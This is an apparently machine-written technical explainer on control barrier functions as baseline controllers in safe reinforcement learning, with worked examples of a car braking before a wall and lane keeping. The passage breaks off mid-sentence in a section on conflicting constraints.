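# Baseline Controllers for Safe Reinforcement Learning Built from Control Barrier Functions

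## Background: learning under safety limits, and what a baseline controller is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. On a physical machine the errors are a problem, because a drone can crash many times before the program flies it well. In safe reinforcement learning, a baseline controller is one that engineers design from a model of the system, before or during learning. It can serve as a safe starting point for learning, a standard of comparison, or a source of corrections when the learned behaviour would cause harm. Control barrier functions, which come from control theory, are one way to build a baseline controller. They use a measure of distance from danger to limit the actions the machine may take next.

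### The control loop

A vehicle that must stay in its lane shows the parts of a control problem. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use such a task as a test. The state x of their vehicle consists of its sideways offset y from the middle of the lane, its speed v and its heading angle ψ. The action u consists of an acceleration a and a turning rate r. At every control step a computer reads the state, picks an action and holds it until the next step. Meanwhile the vehicle moves according to its dynamics, the law that gives the rate of change of the state. In the simplest model of such a vehicle the dynamics are

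dy/dt = v sin ψ,  dv/dt = a,  dψ/dt = r.

The actuators limit a to between −5 and 5 m/s² and r to between −1 and 1 radian per second. The vehicle counts as safe while it is within 1.8 metres of the middle of the lane and its heading is within 60 degrees of the lane's direction.

This is a case of the general model that the rest of the discussion uses:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,  with u in U.

The drift f(x) is how the state changes when the input is zero, and the matrix g(x) gives the effect of each input on each part of the state. For the vehicle, f(x) is (v sin ψ, 0, 0), and g(x) passes a to the speed and r to the heading. U is the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver. Control theorists call the model control-affine because u enters only through multiplication by g(x), never squared or inside a sine. The functions f and g can still be strongly nonlinear in x, but they must be locally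 Lipschitz, which rules out jumps and infinitely steep changes. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) explains that most barrier methods assume this form because it makes the safety condition linear in u, so a computer can find a safe action in real time.

Neither input moves the vehicle sideways directly. Suppose the vehicle is 10 centimetres inside the limit, travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 30 degrees outward. It crosses the limit in about 0.04 seconds, but straightening out at the maximum turning rate takes about half a second. No available action can therefore keep the vehicle safe, even though it is still inside the limit.

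### Reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule that maps the observed state to an action, nowadays usually a neural network. After each action the learner receives a reward, a single number. In the lane-keeping task the reward is the negative of a weighted error in following a reference path. Training adjusts the network to raise the return, the expected sum of rewards over time:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵏ r(x_k, u_k) ],

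where π is the policy, k counts control steps, r(x_k, u_k) is the reward at step k, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also train a critic, Q(x, u), which estimates the return that follows from taking action u in state x and obeying the policy afterwards. The critic should satisfy

Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ Q(x′, π(x′)),

where x′ is the next state. Because this equation links neighbouring steps, the learner can improve its estimates without waiting for a whole run to finish.

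Model-free algorithms do all this without f and g. They learn from experience alone which actions bring high reward, so they have to explore, meaning they try actions other than the best one known so far, often by adding random noise. Some of those actions will be dangerous. Reinforcement learning papers usually write s and a for state and action. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, treat these as the x and u of control theory, sampled at the control steps.

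### Why penalties and cost limits fall short

Subtracting points for dangerous behavior may not prevent it. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision. The learner may still choose to collide if enough reward lies beyond the collision, if the designer scaled the penalty badly, or if the critic's estimates are poor in that region. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 extra points and ends in a collision once in a hundred attempts. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut every time. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to know the rewards and risks in advance. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, also objects that fixed penalties rely on a hand-picked weight to balance reward against safety, and that high-reward runs that break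 the safety budget can still score higher than runs that stay within it.

A more principled approach keeps danger out of the reward altogether. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step produces a cost c as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 whenever the vehicle is outside its lane. The policy must then maximise J(π) subject to

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵏ c(x_k, u_k) ] ≤ d,

where d is a budget. The usual method of solution is Lagrangian. The learner maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), and after each round it updates the multiplier λ by

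λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

with η a small step size. The multiplier works as a price on danger, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls when the policy is under it. No one has to guess the right penalty.

However, the budget limits only the average cost across runs. If it allows one unsafe step per run, ignoring discounting, a policy can complete 99 runs without a violation, spend 100 steps outside the lane in the next, and still be exactly within budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a constraint does not cap the cost of every individual run. Setting the budget d to zero would rule out violations in theory, since costs are never negative, but the difficulty is then in learning a policy that meets it. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) impose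 the constraint at every state, which requires a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state and a second neural network to represent them. They note that the multipliers lag behind the policy, so training swings between too little punishment, which leads to violations, and too much, which leads to excessive caution. Their method damps these swings, and they prove that it converges to a policy that is both safe and optimal, but the proof covers only the policy that training approaches in the limit. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) had already criticized Lagrangian methods in general for offering little assurance about the policies used during training.

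In the lane-keeping experiment, Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes with each trained policy. One of the methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO), restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within budget.

| Method, from Yun and colleagues | Episodes without a violation | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
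| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m |
| Control barrier function as a filter | 100% | 1.75 m |

The reference path swings 2.5 metres to each side, well past the 1.8-metre limit, so reward and safety conflict by design. Violations would probably be rarer in tasks where the two mostly agree. The high penalty worked here, and it tracked the path better than the barrier filter. But on a second task, in which a quadrotor flies a loop under a ceiling, a few episodes with the high penalty broke the limit, the worst by 4 millimetres. A breach that small is tolerable for many purposes, but the penalty gives no reason to expect the next episode to be safe. A safety guarantee is also possible with a smaller loss of performance. The method that Yun and colleagues propose, which also rests on a barrier function, had no violations and a sideways error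 of 0.53 metres.

All of these figures describe policies after training. Safety is worse during training, and no choice of penalty or budget fixes this, because a cost signal registers a crash only after it happens. As Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, a learner without a model has to discover what is safe by interacting with the environment, so its early interactions may be unsafe.

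Guerrier and colleagues group safe reinforcement learning methods by the type of constraint they use. Soft constraints encourage safe behaviour, probabilistic constraints bound the chance of a violation, and hard constraints are enforced during training by changing the learner's actions before they take effect. Changing an action requires some idea of what to do instead, which a baseline controller supplies.

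### Three roles for a baseline controller

A baseline controller must be safe, or at least much safer than an untrained policy, and its designer must be able to explain why. It does not need to perform the task well. Such a controller can serve in any of three roles.

As a reference, the baseline controller provides behaviour for the learner to imitate or improve on, and a level of performance to compare the result with. In the lane-keeping task, it could be a conservative steering law that keeps the vehicle near the middle of the lane.

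A baseline controller used as a fallback takes over completely when the learned policy is heading toward an unsafe state. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an override of this kind, triggered by a one-step-ahead safety check, with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same check. On a simulated quadrotor, the override had no violations, by construction, while the penalised learner had a violation rate of up to 35.40% even with the best version saved during training, and 59.35% with the final version.

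A filter leaves the policy's action unchanged if it is safe and otherwise adjusts it as little as possible. For example, if the policy selects a sharp left turn but only a gentle one is safe, the vehicle turns gently left. A fallback would discard that action and steer toward the middle of the lane.

The word "baseline" has two other meanings in the same literature, which causes confusion. In reports of experiments, it usually means a rival algorithm. Yun and colleagues compare their method with seven such baselines, including the penalties and CPO from the table above and a barrier filter. Chow and colleagues use the word both for rival algorithms and for a safe policy from which their method starts.

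The other meaning belongs to policy-gradient algorithms, which estimate the direction in which to change the policy's parameters from the average of

∇log π(u|x) · (G − b(x)),

where π(u|x) is the probability of choosing action u in state x, G is the return that followed, and b(x) is the baseline. Any function of the state alone will do for b, because ∇log π(u|x) averages to zero over the policy's own actions. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average as it was, while a good choice makes the individual samples scatter less. This baseline is a number in a calculation and never controls anything. Bista describes a version for language models in which several answers to the same prompt supply it.

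### From safe exploration to barrier functions

The idea of learning from a safe but mediocre controller is older than the use of barrier functions in safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, define a "baseline behavior" by three assumptions: it can demonstrate the task safely; in unfamiliar states, it can suggest actions that reduce the chance of an accident and lead back to familiar states; and it is far from optimal, which leaves room for learning to improve on it.

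Their algorithm first copies the baseline controller by storing pairs of states and actions in memory. A new state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. The learner then explores by adding random noise to the stored actions, and the baseline takes over whenever the learner enters an unknown state.

One of their tests was a simulated car that had to park without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The standard deviation σ of the exploration noise set the level of risk. At σ = 0.0009, the car had no collisions but hardly improved on the baseline. At σ = 0.09, it earned the most reward, about 3,050 points over 500 trials, while the baseline would have earned about 2,400 at its average rate. But it also collided about 79 times. Ten times that noise led to more collisions and less reward. In another test, the researchers turned exploration off and raised the standard deviation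 of the noise in the steering itself from 0.1 to 0.3. The car kept hitting the wall, although the same stored policy had avoided collisions at the lower noise level.

The baseline made exploration safer but did not eliminate the danger, partly because the algorithm treats unfamiliar states as risky. It measures unfamiliarity by distance from stored experience, which is a rough guide to danger and doesn't account for where the wall is or how fast the car is approaching it. A controller with a model of the dynamics can calculate both.

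Researchers brought control barrier functions into reinforcement learning around 2018 and 2019. Cheng and colleagues cite several earlier model-based methods, from 2017 and 2018, that guaranteed safety during learning, but in their view these either neglected exploration and performance or relied on backup controllers that did not guide the learner. They present their algorithm, RL-CBF, as the first to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free learning, and they tested it on an inverted pendulum and a simulated line of cars. Their controller adds to each proposed action the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition, an inequality that limits how fast the measure of safety may fall. Unlike García and Fernández's baseline, it needs an estimate of f and g, which may be crude, and some bound on the estimate's error.

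## Safety functions and control barrier functions

Any controller built on a barrier function, including Cheng and colleagues', needs a number that separates safe states from unsafe ones and a rule for how fast that number may fall. A car driving straight toward a wall is a simpler example of both than the lane-keeping vehicle. Its state is the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v toward it, in metres per second. The action u is an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so f(x) = (−v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). The car must stay at least 2 metres from the wall.

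### Safe sets and forward invariance

A safety function h gives every state a number that is zero or positive where the state counts as safe and negative elsewhere. The obvious choice for the car is h = d − 2, the distance it can still cover before it breaks the 2-metre rule. The safe set is the set of all states that count as safe,

C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 },

and its boundary consists of the states where h is exactly zero.

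A car that is inside C now may be about to leave it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines safety as forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts in a set stays in it. The paper traces the idea to computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced safety in 1977 as a property of programs. Safety means that bad things never happen, and its counterpart, liveness, means that good things eventually do, so a car that stays parked 50 metres from the wall satisfies safety but not liveness.

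Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the system, since a reckless driver may leave a set that a cautious driver never leaves. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes it from controlled invariance, which requires only that some controller within the actuator limits can keep the state inside the set. The safe set of h = d − 2 is not even controlled invariant. It contains the state d = 3 m, v = 10 m/s, but a car braking at 5 m/s² from that speed needs 10 metres to stop.

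### The rate of change of h

Both the drift and the input make h change. By the chain rule, the total rate is the gradient of h multiplied by the rate of change of the state:

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u.

L_f h and L_g h are the Lie derivatives of h along f and g. L_f h is the rate at which h would change with zero input. L_g h has one entry for each input, which is the change in dh/dt when that input increases by one unit. The rate dh/dt is linear in u because the dynamics are.

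The link between this rate and forward invariance goes back to a 1942 paper in German by the Osaka mathematician Mitio Nagumo. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version. By the modern form of Nagumo's theorem, the safe set of a system without inputs is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary, provided that the gradient of h is not zero there. Without the gradient condition, dh/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary doesn't guarantee invariance. For example, if a point moves left along a line at speed 1 and h = x³, then dh/dt = −3x² = 0 at x = 0, but the point still continues into the unsafe region.

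The theorem's condition applies only at the boundary, so a controller that follows it literally does nothing until the system reaches the boundary and then intervenes abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that control laws of this type are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Earlier barrier methods instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. With h = d − 2, that rule would forbid the car to approach the wall, even from a kilometre away.

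### The barrier condition

In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues let h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h), or written out, L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary h = 0, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's dh/dt ≥ 0. Because α is increasing, a state deep inside the safe set may move toward the boundary faster than a state close to it. Outside the set h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. If noise or model error pushes the state out, any action that meets the condition therefore brings it back toward the set.

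The usual choice is linear, α(h) = αh, where the second α is a positive constant in units of one over seconds. For this case the proof of safety takes two lines. Multiply dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 by e^(αt), which is always positive:

d/dt [ e^(αt) h(t) ] = e^(αt) ( dh/dt + αh ) ≥ 0.

The product e^(αt) h(t) therefore never falls below its initial value, h(0), and so

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt).

If h(0) is zero or positive, the right-hand side never becomes negative, so the state never leaves the safe set. With α = 1, h can lose at most 63% of its value in a second, and with α = 0.5 at most 39%. When α is not linear, the comparison lemma gives a similar bound, with the solution of dy/dt = −α(y) in place of the exponential.

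The choice of α also affects how the robot behaves, and *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes the trade-off. A steep α lets the robot approach an obstacle quickly and brake late, when stopping may take more force than the actuators can supply. A shallow α slows the robot far from any obstacle and can keep it out of areas it could safely enter.

Digital controllers act in steps, so many papers use a discrete form of the condition:

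h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

Applying the discrete condition k times gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − η)^k h(x_0), the counterpart of the exponential bound. *Toward Safety-Aware Informative Motion Planning for Legged Robots* (2021) uses this condition for a two-legged robot, whose motion from one stride to the next is discrete. With η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe, while a value close to 0 allows h to decrease only slightly per step. If the continuous condition with a linear α holds throughout a step of length Δt, the discrete one holds with η = 1 − e^(−αΔt), which is about 0.095 for α = 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds. The converse is false because h could drop below zero between two steps and return above zero by the next measurement.

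The discrete form also takes more computation. The next value of h is usually nonlinear in u, even when dh/dt is linear in u. *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) shows that finding a safe action then means solving a nonlinear optimisation problem instead of the quadratic one that suffices in continuous time.

### Relative degree and the braking distance

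For the car with h = d − 2, L_f h is −v and L_g h is 0. The barrier condition with a linear α becomes

−v ≥ −α(d − 2), that is, v ≤ α(d − 2).

The acceleration u does not appear in the condition, so at any given state either every action satisfies it or none does. Suppose α = 1 and the car starts at d = 20 and v = 10. Since 10 is less than 18, even full acceleration satisfies the condition. If the driver keeps accelerating at 5 m/s², the condition holds for about half a second, until the car is 14.5 metres from the wall and moving at 12.5 m/s. Just after that, no action satisfies it. Stopping from that speed takes 15.5 metres, so even with full braking the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

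Control theorists describe the problem by the relative degree of h, the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the input appears. The first derivative of d − 2 is −v and the second is −u, so d − 2 has relative degree two. This is common in mechanical systems because, as *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains, safety usually concerns position, while forces act on acceleration by Newton's second law. The lane-keeping vehicle has the same difficulty with its sideways offset. The relative degree also depends on the model. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), an object approaching a wall has relative degree one if the controller sets its velocity directly and two if it sets the acceleration.

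The car needs a safety function that takes speed into account. A car that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. If the designer assumes braking at 4 m/s², somewhat less than the car can manage, the braking distance is v²/8, and the new safety function is

h = d − 2 − v²/8.

It measures the distance to spare after allowing for braking. At d = 20 and v = 10, the braking distance is 12.5 metres and h = 5.5. The car could continue at 10 m/s for another 5.5 metres, or 0.55 seconds, before it had to start braking at 4 m/s². The rate of change is now

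dh/dt = −v − (v/4)u,

so L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/4. The input appears in the first derivative whenever the car is moving, and braking makes h fall more slowly or even rise. When the car is stationary both terms are zero, and every action meets the condition as long as h is not negative. Otherwise, for a car moving toward the wall, the condition sets an upper limit on u, which the next section works out. A controller that respects this limit with α = 1, starting from h = 5.5, still has at least 2.0 metres to spare after one second and 0.7 after two.

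Ames and colleagues use the same idea for lane keeping. The car's sideways displacement y from the middle of the lane must stay within 0.9 metres. They take the distance left on the side the car is drifting toward and subtract (dy/dt)²/(2a_max), the distance needed to cancel the sideways speed at the maximum allowed acceleration a_max. Lin and colleagues use a similar function for a moving point between two walls, where the braking term for each wall is zero when the point is moving away from that wall.

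### What makes a safety function a control barrier function

Anyone can write down a safety function. It is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is a single function α such that, at every state of the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the barrier condition. In symbols,

max over u in U of [ L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ] ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0.

Many papers require this condition to hold on a region larger than the safe set, so that a state just outside can also recover. U must be the set of inputs that are actually available. The function h = d − 2 − v²/8 satisfies the condition. If the car is moving toward the wall, braking at 4 m/s² makes dh/dt zero, which is enough for any α, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². If it is reversing away from the wall, u = 0 makes h increase.

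Ames and colleagues give the main theorem in their 2019 survey. If h is a CBF and its gradient is not zero on the boundary, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that always satisfies the barrier condition makes the safe set forward invariant. The theorem requires continuity because the definition of a CBF guarantees only that a suitable action exists at each state separately. *SafeSpace* (2026) adds that solving an optimisation at every state can combine these actions into a continuous controller.

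Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some such controller keeps the state in it, then h is a CBF on the set. The barrier condition therefore does not exclude any closed and bounded set that a controller could keep safe. Ames and colleagues show by example why the set must be bounded. For a certain two-dimensional system with h = x₂ − x₁², the rate of change of h is x₁h + 1. On the boundary, where h = 0, this rate equals 1, so the state can never leave the set. But at any fixed positive h, the rate decreases without limit as x₁ becomes more negative, so no function α of h can bound it from below.

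A function can be invalid even if u appears in dh/dt. Suppose the designer assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² and uses h = d − 2 − v²/16, but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². Full braking then gives dh/dt = −0.375v, which is negative on the boundary, where the condition requires at least zero. The state d = 8.25, v = 10 counts as safe under this function, but the car needs 10 metres to stop.

A less obvious failure comes from a rule of thumb for drivers. For adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another, Ames and colleagues first required the gap to be at least 1.8 seconds times the speed. The corresponding function for the car and the wall would be h = d − 2 − 1.8v, with dh/dt = −v − 1.8u. Full braking gives dh/dt = 9 − v, so on the boundary the condition can be met only at speeds up to 9 m/s. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) states the general rule that, if the inputs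 are unbounded, the condition has to be checked only at states where L_g h = 0. Here there are none, so unlimited braking would remove the problem. In the cruise-control simulation, the first controller had no force limit and exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. Ames and colleagues then constructed new barrier functions that account for the maximum braking force.

Kim calls a function whose safe set respects the safety specification a candidate CBF until someone has verified the CBF condition under the real input limits. Kim argues that without this check a safety theorem is circular, because it assumes that a safe action always exists and concludes that the system is safe. Kim gives the example of an object that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light. The object is still safe if judged by position alone, so the circular theorem would certify it.

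Kim also tested how much a successful demonstration proves. Simulated robots crossed a 10-by-10-metre area with ten randomly placed round obstacles, 100 times in each configuration. Robots controlled by velocity never collided, whether they used a barrier condition or a naive rule that only required the predicted next position to be clear. Such robots can stop instantly, so almost any sensible rule keeps them safe. When the input was acceleration, limited to 5 m/s², the naive rule, now looking two steps ahead, led to collisions in 87 to 93% of trials. A barrier condition adapted to relative degree two led to no collisions at its two lowest settings of α, but to collisions in up to 82% of trials at the highest. Kim notes that the collision-free runs do not prove those settings are valid. The results are still a good reason to discount safety demonstrations on robots modelled without inertia.

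Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a candidate can fail. The first is that the set contains states from which no controller can recover, as with h = d − 2, so changing α cannot help. In their example with two walls, they doubled the constant in the condition when the optimisation first ran out of safe actions. This restored a solution for a while, but the point still left the allowed region. The second is that a controller can keep the state within the set, but the chosen h or α is unsuitable. For one system whose state had to stay between −1 and 1, the function 1 − x² failed with one value of α and worked when they doubled it. With an intermediate value, 1 − x² failed but 1 − x⁴, which describes the same safe set, worked. Finding a function that passes the test can be hard. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes verification as "notoriously challenging",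 especially for nonlinear systems with tight input limits. A later section covers methods for constructing valid functions.

### The size of h does not measure the degree of safety

Lin and colleagues prove that a larger h does not indicate greater safety inside the safe set. Given a valid CBF, one can choose any finite number of interior states, assign each one any positive value and any gradient, and construct another valid CBF that has the same safe set and matches those values and gradients at those states.

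For example, a car parked 7.5 metres from the wall and a car 20 metres away moving at 10 m/s both have h = 5.5. For speeds of zero or more, multiplying h by 1 + v leaves the safe set unchanged and still gives a valid function, but it raises the moving car's value to 60.5 and leaves the parked car's at 5.5. Dividing by 1 + v instead lowers the moving car's value to 0.5. A reward that simply adds a multiple of h depends on this arbitrary choice of scaling.

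Lin and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of the available control authority that the system needs at the most demanding point of the boundary. This fraction depends only on the set, the dynamics and the input limits. For h = d − 2 − v²/8 it is 4/5, or 0.8, so the car has a fifth of its braking power in reserve. For the function that assumed braking at 8 m/s² it is 1.6, and any value above 1 means that no controller can always keep the system in the set.

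### Related functions

CBFs are modeled on control Lyapunov functions. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and at every state some available action satisfies dV/dt ≤ −κ(V), where κ, like α, is increasing and zero at zero. This inequality resembles the one for CBFs, but it requires V to shrink to zero, while h can rise or fall as long as it stays at or above zero. One could use V for safety by choosing a level c such that every state with V ≤ c is safe. Ames and colleagues point out that this would make every smaller level invariant too, so a car that had come close to its target could never move away again, even where that was harmless.

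A controller can combine a Lyapunov function with a barrier function. For the cruise-control problem, Ames and colleagues use the Lyapunov function V = (v − v_d)², where v is the car's speed and v_d is the driver's chosen speed, and put both functions' conditions into one optimisation. The optimisation penalises violations of the Lyapunov condition and does not allow violations of the barrier condition. In simulation, a car set to 22 m/s reached that speed when traffic allowed and otherwise settled to the speed of the car ahead.

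The word "barrier" comes from numerical optimisation, where it means a term such as −log h that is added to the objective and grows to infinity at the edge of the permitted region. This term keeps the solution inside the region, but it does not involve dynamics or time. The first modern CBFs adopted this shape, using a function such as B = 1/h and limiting how fast B could grow. Ames and colleagues later preferred h itself, because infinite values are undesirable in embedded computers and a function that goes to infinity at the boundary is of no use outside it.

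Researchers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s to prove that a system without inputs is safe. An engineer first fixes the controller, then looks for a function that is zero or negative at all starting states, positive at all unsafe states, and never increasing along a trajectory. For example, a certificate could prove that a particular braking rule keeps the car away from the wall. A CBF instead gives a range of acceptable actions at each state and lets the controller choose among them. This makes it suitable for use with a learned policy, whose behaviour no one knows in advance.

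In constrained reinforcement learning, a learner may train a second critic to estimate future cost. Like h, this critic measures danger, but its values change with the current policy. A neural network can also represent h, but it is only a candidate barrier function until someone shows that an available action satisfies the barrier condition at every state of its safe set. A policy trained with the barrier condition only as a penalty is, in Kim's terms, "safety-informed" but not safe.

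## The set of admissible actions

Once the state is fixed, L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are just numbers, and only the action u is left to choose. With a = L_g h(x) and b = −L_f h(x) − α(h(x)), the barrier condition becomes

a · u ≥ b.

This is one linear inequality. With a single input, it sets either a lower or an upper limit. With two inputs, it allows half of a plane, and with more, it allows a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The vector a is perpendicular to that boundary and points into the allowed side.

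The actuators can reach only part of the half-space. The admissible action set is that part:

K(x) = { u in U : L_g h(x) u ≥ −L_f h(x) − α(h(x)) }.

If U is a box, with separate limits on each input, K(x) is the part of the box on one side of a hyperplane. This set is convex, so any weighted average of two admissible actions is also admissible. If L_g h is zero, the action has no effect on dh/dt, so K(x) is either all of U or empty.

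For the car approaching the wall, h = d − 2 − v²/8 and dh/dt = −v − vu/4. At d = 20 and v = 10, h is 5.5, and with α = 1 the condition is

−10 − 2.5u ≥ −5.5, that is, u ≤ −1.8.

The car has to brake at 1.8 m/s² or more, although it still has 5.5 metres to spare. It can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², so the admissible set is the interval [−5, −1.8].

### How α changes the size of the set

At any positive speed, the car's condition becomes u ≤ 4αh/v − 4. The table shows the admissible interval at 10 m/s for several distances and three values of α.

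| Distance d | h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 25.5 | [−5, 1.1] | [−5, 5] | [−5, 5] |
| 20 m | 5.5 | [−5, −2.9] | [−5, −1.8] | [−5, 0.4] |
| 16 m | 1.5 | [−5, −3.7] | [−5, −3.4] | [−5, −2.8] |
| 14.5 m | 0 | [−5, −4] | [−5, −4] | [−5, −4] |
| 13.5 m | −1 | [−5, −4.2] | [−5, −4.4] | [−5, −4.8] |

A larger α allows more actions inside the safe set and fewer outside it, where it requires a faster return to the set. On the boundary, α has no effect because α(0) = 0. At 13.5 metres, which is outside the safe set, any α above 2.5 leaves no admissible action.

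When the input first appears in the second or a higher derivative of h, engineers often apply the barrier condition in stages, with a separate gain (the constant α) at each stage. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the earlier gains help define the set that the controller keeps invariant, while raising the last gain leaves that set unchanged and can only relax the condition inside it.

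A steeper α loosens the condition at a given state, but it also lets the system get closer to the boundary, where, as Kim warns, the condition may require more braking than the actuators can supply. For the car, the table's fourth row shows that the most braking required anywhere in the safe set is 4 m/s² for every α, so a steep α is harmless. It is dangerous when h is based on more braking than the brakes can deliver. Kim therefore says that a failed condition is often a sign that the intended safe set is too large.

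### Testing whether the set is empty

K(x) is nonempty exactly when the CBF condition holds at x, meaning that the largest dh/dt available in U is at least −α(h). A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so setting each input to its upper limit if its entry in L_g h is positive, and to its lower limit if the entry is negative, gives this maximum. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) uses the corners in this way to compute the smallest value of α(h) that leaves an action available at a given state.

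The function h = d − 2 − v²/16 is based on the false assumption that the car can brake at 8 m/s². Its derivative is dh/dt = −v − vu/8. At d = 8.25 and v = 10, which is on the boundary, the condition is u ≤ −8. The car can't brake that hard, and changing α makes no difference because h = 0 there.

The set becomes empty well before the boundary. At 10 m/s with α = 1 it is empty as soon as the car is less than 12 metres from the wall. By coincidence, that is also the last point from which full braking still respects the 2-metre rule. With other values of α the two points differ:

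- With α = 0.5, the set is already empty at 14 metres, where the condition requires braking at 5.7 m/s². Yet full braking would stop the car 4 metres from the wall.
- With α = 2, the condition at 11 metres requires braking at only 3.6 m/s². The set is not empty, but the car would need 5.6 m/s² to stop in time, so a violation is already inevitable.

An empty set is a warning about the combination of h, α and U, but it may come too early or too late. A non-empty set at the current state indicates a safe future only if h is a valid CBF. According to *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025), designers often choose α and assume without checking that it is adequate, so the optimisation that selects an action may later have no feasible solution. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) similarly criticises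 earlier work on CBFs for implicitly assuming that the chosen action would respect actuator limits. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues includes these limits in its definition of a CBF, but the basic optimisation it presents assumes unlimited inputs.

### Several constraints at once

Most machines must avoid more than one thing. Each safety function adds a half-space, and an admissible action must lie in all of these half-spaces and in U. Such an action may not exist, even if each constraint can be satisfied separately.

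Suppose a lorry is following the car closely, and a second barrier condition forbids braking harder than 1 m/s². The wall requires u ≤ −1.8 and the lorry requires u ≥ −1, so the car can satisfy either condition but not both. When all the constraints act on a single input, as here, an admissible action exists exactly when the largest lower limit does not exceed the smallest upper limit, counting the actuator limits. Mousavi and colleagues extend this test to systems with several inputs whose constraints fall into groups, each acting along one direction.

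Adding constraints together can show that they conflict, whatever their directions. The wall's condition is −u ≥ 1.8 and the lorry's is u ≥ −1. Their sum is 0 ≥ 0.8, which is false, so no action satisfies both. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, states that if no action satisfies all the constraints, then some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, cancels u and leaves a false statement.

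Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give an example in two dimensions. A point moves in a plane with acceleration (u₁, u₂), each component between −1 and 1. Two walls meet in a corner ahead of it. In one version of the example the walls are at right angles, the corner is at the origin, and the point is at (−0.25, 0), moving toward the corner at speed 1. Each wall has a valid CBF, and the two conditions are

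u₁ + u₂ ≤ −2 and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2.

The action (−1, −1) satisfies the first condition and (−1, 1) satisfies the second. Both actions brake the point and steer it away from one wall, but they steer in opposite directions. Adding the conditions gives u₁ ≤ −2, which the actuators cannot produce, so no admissible action satisfies both. The danger is real, since the point needs 0.5 units of distance to stop and the corner is 0.25 away. Both safety functions are zero at this state, so changing α would make no difference. Checking each CBF separately is therefore not enough to show that some action satisfies all the conditions.

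Conflicts between barrier conditions are easier to rule out when inputs are unlimited. In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) consider systems with as many controlled quantities as inputs, where the inputs can influence each quantity independently. They prove that the barrier conditions are always compatible if each quantity must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Their result does not cover bounded inputs.

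A controller can also measure how close its constraints are to a conflict. For drones that must keep apart and stay within radio range, Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, compute

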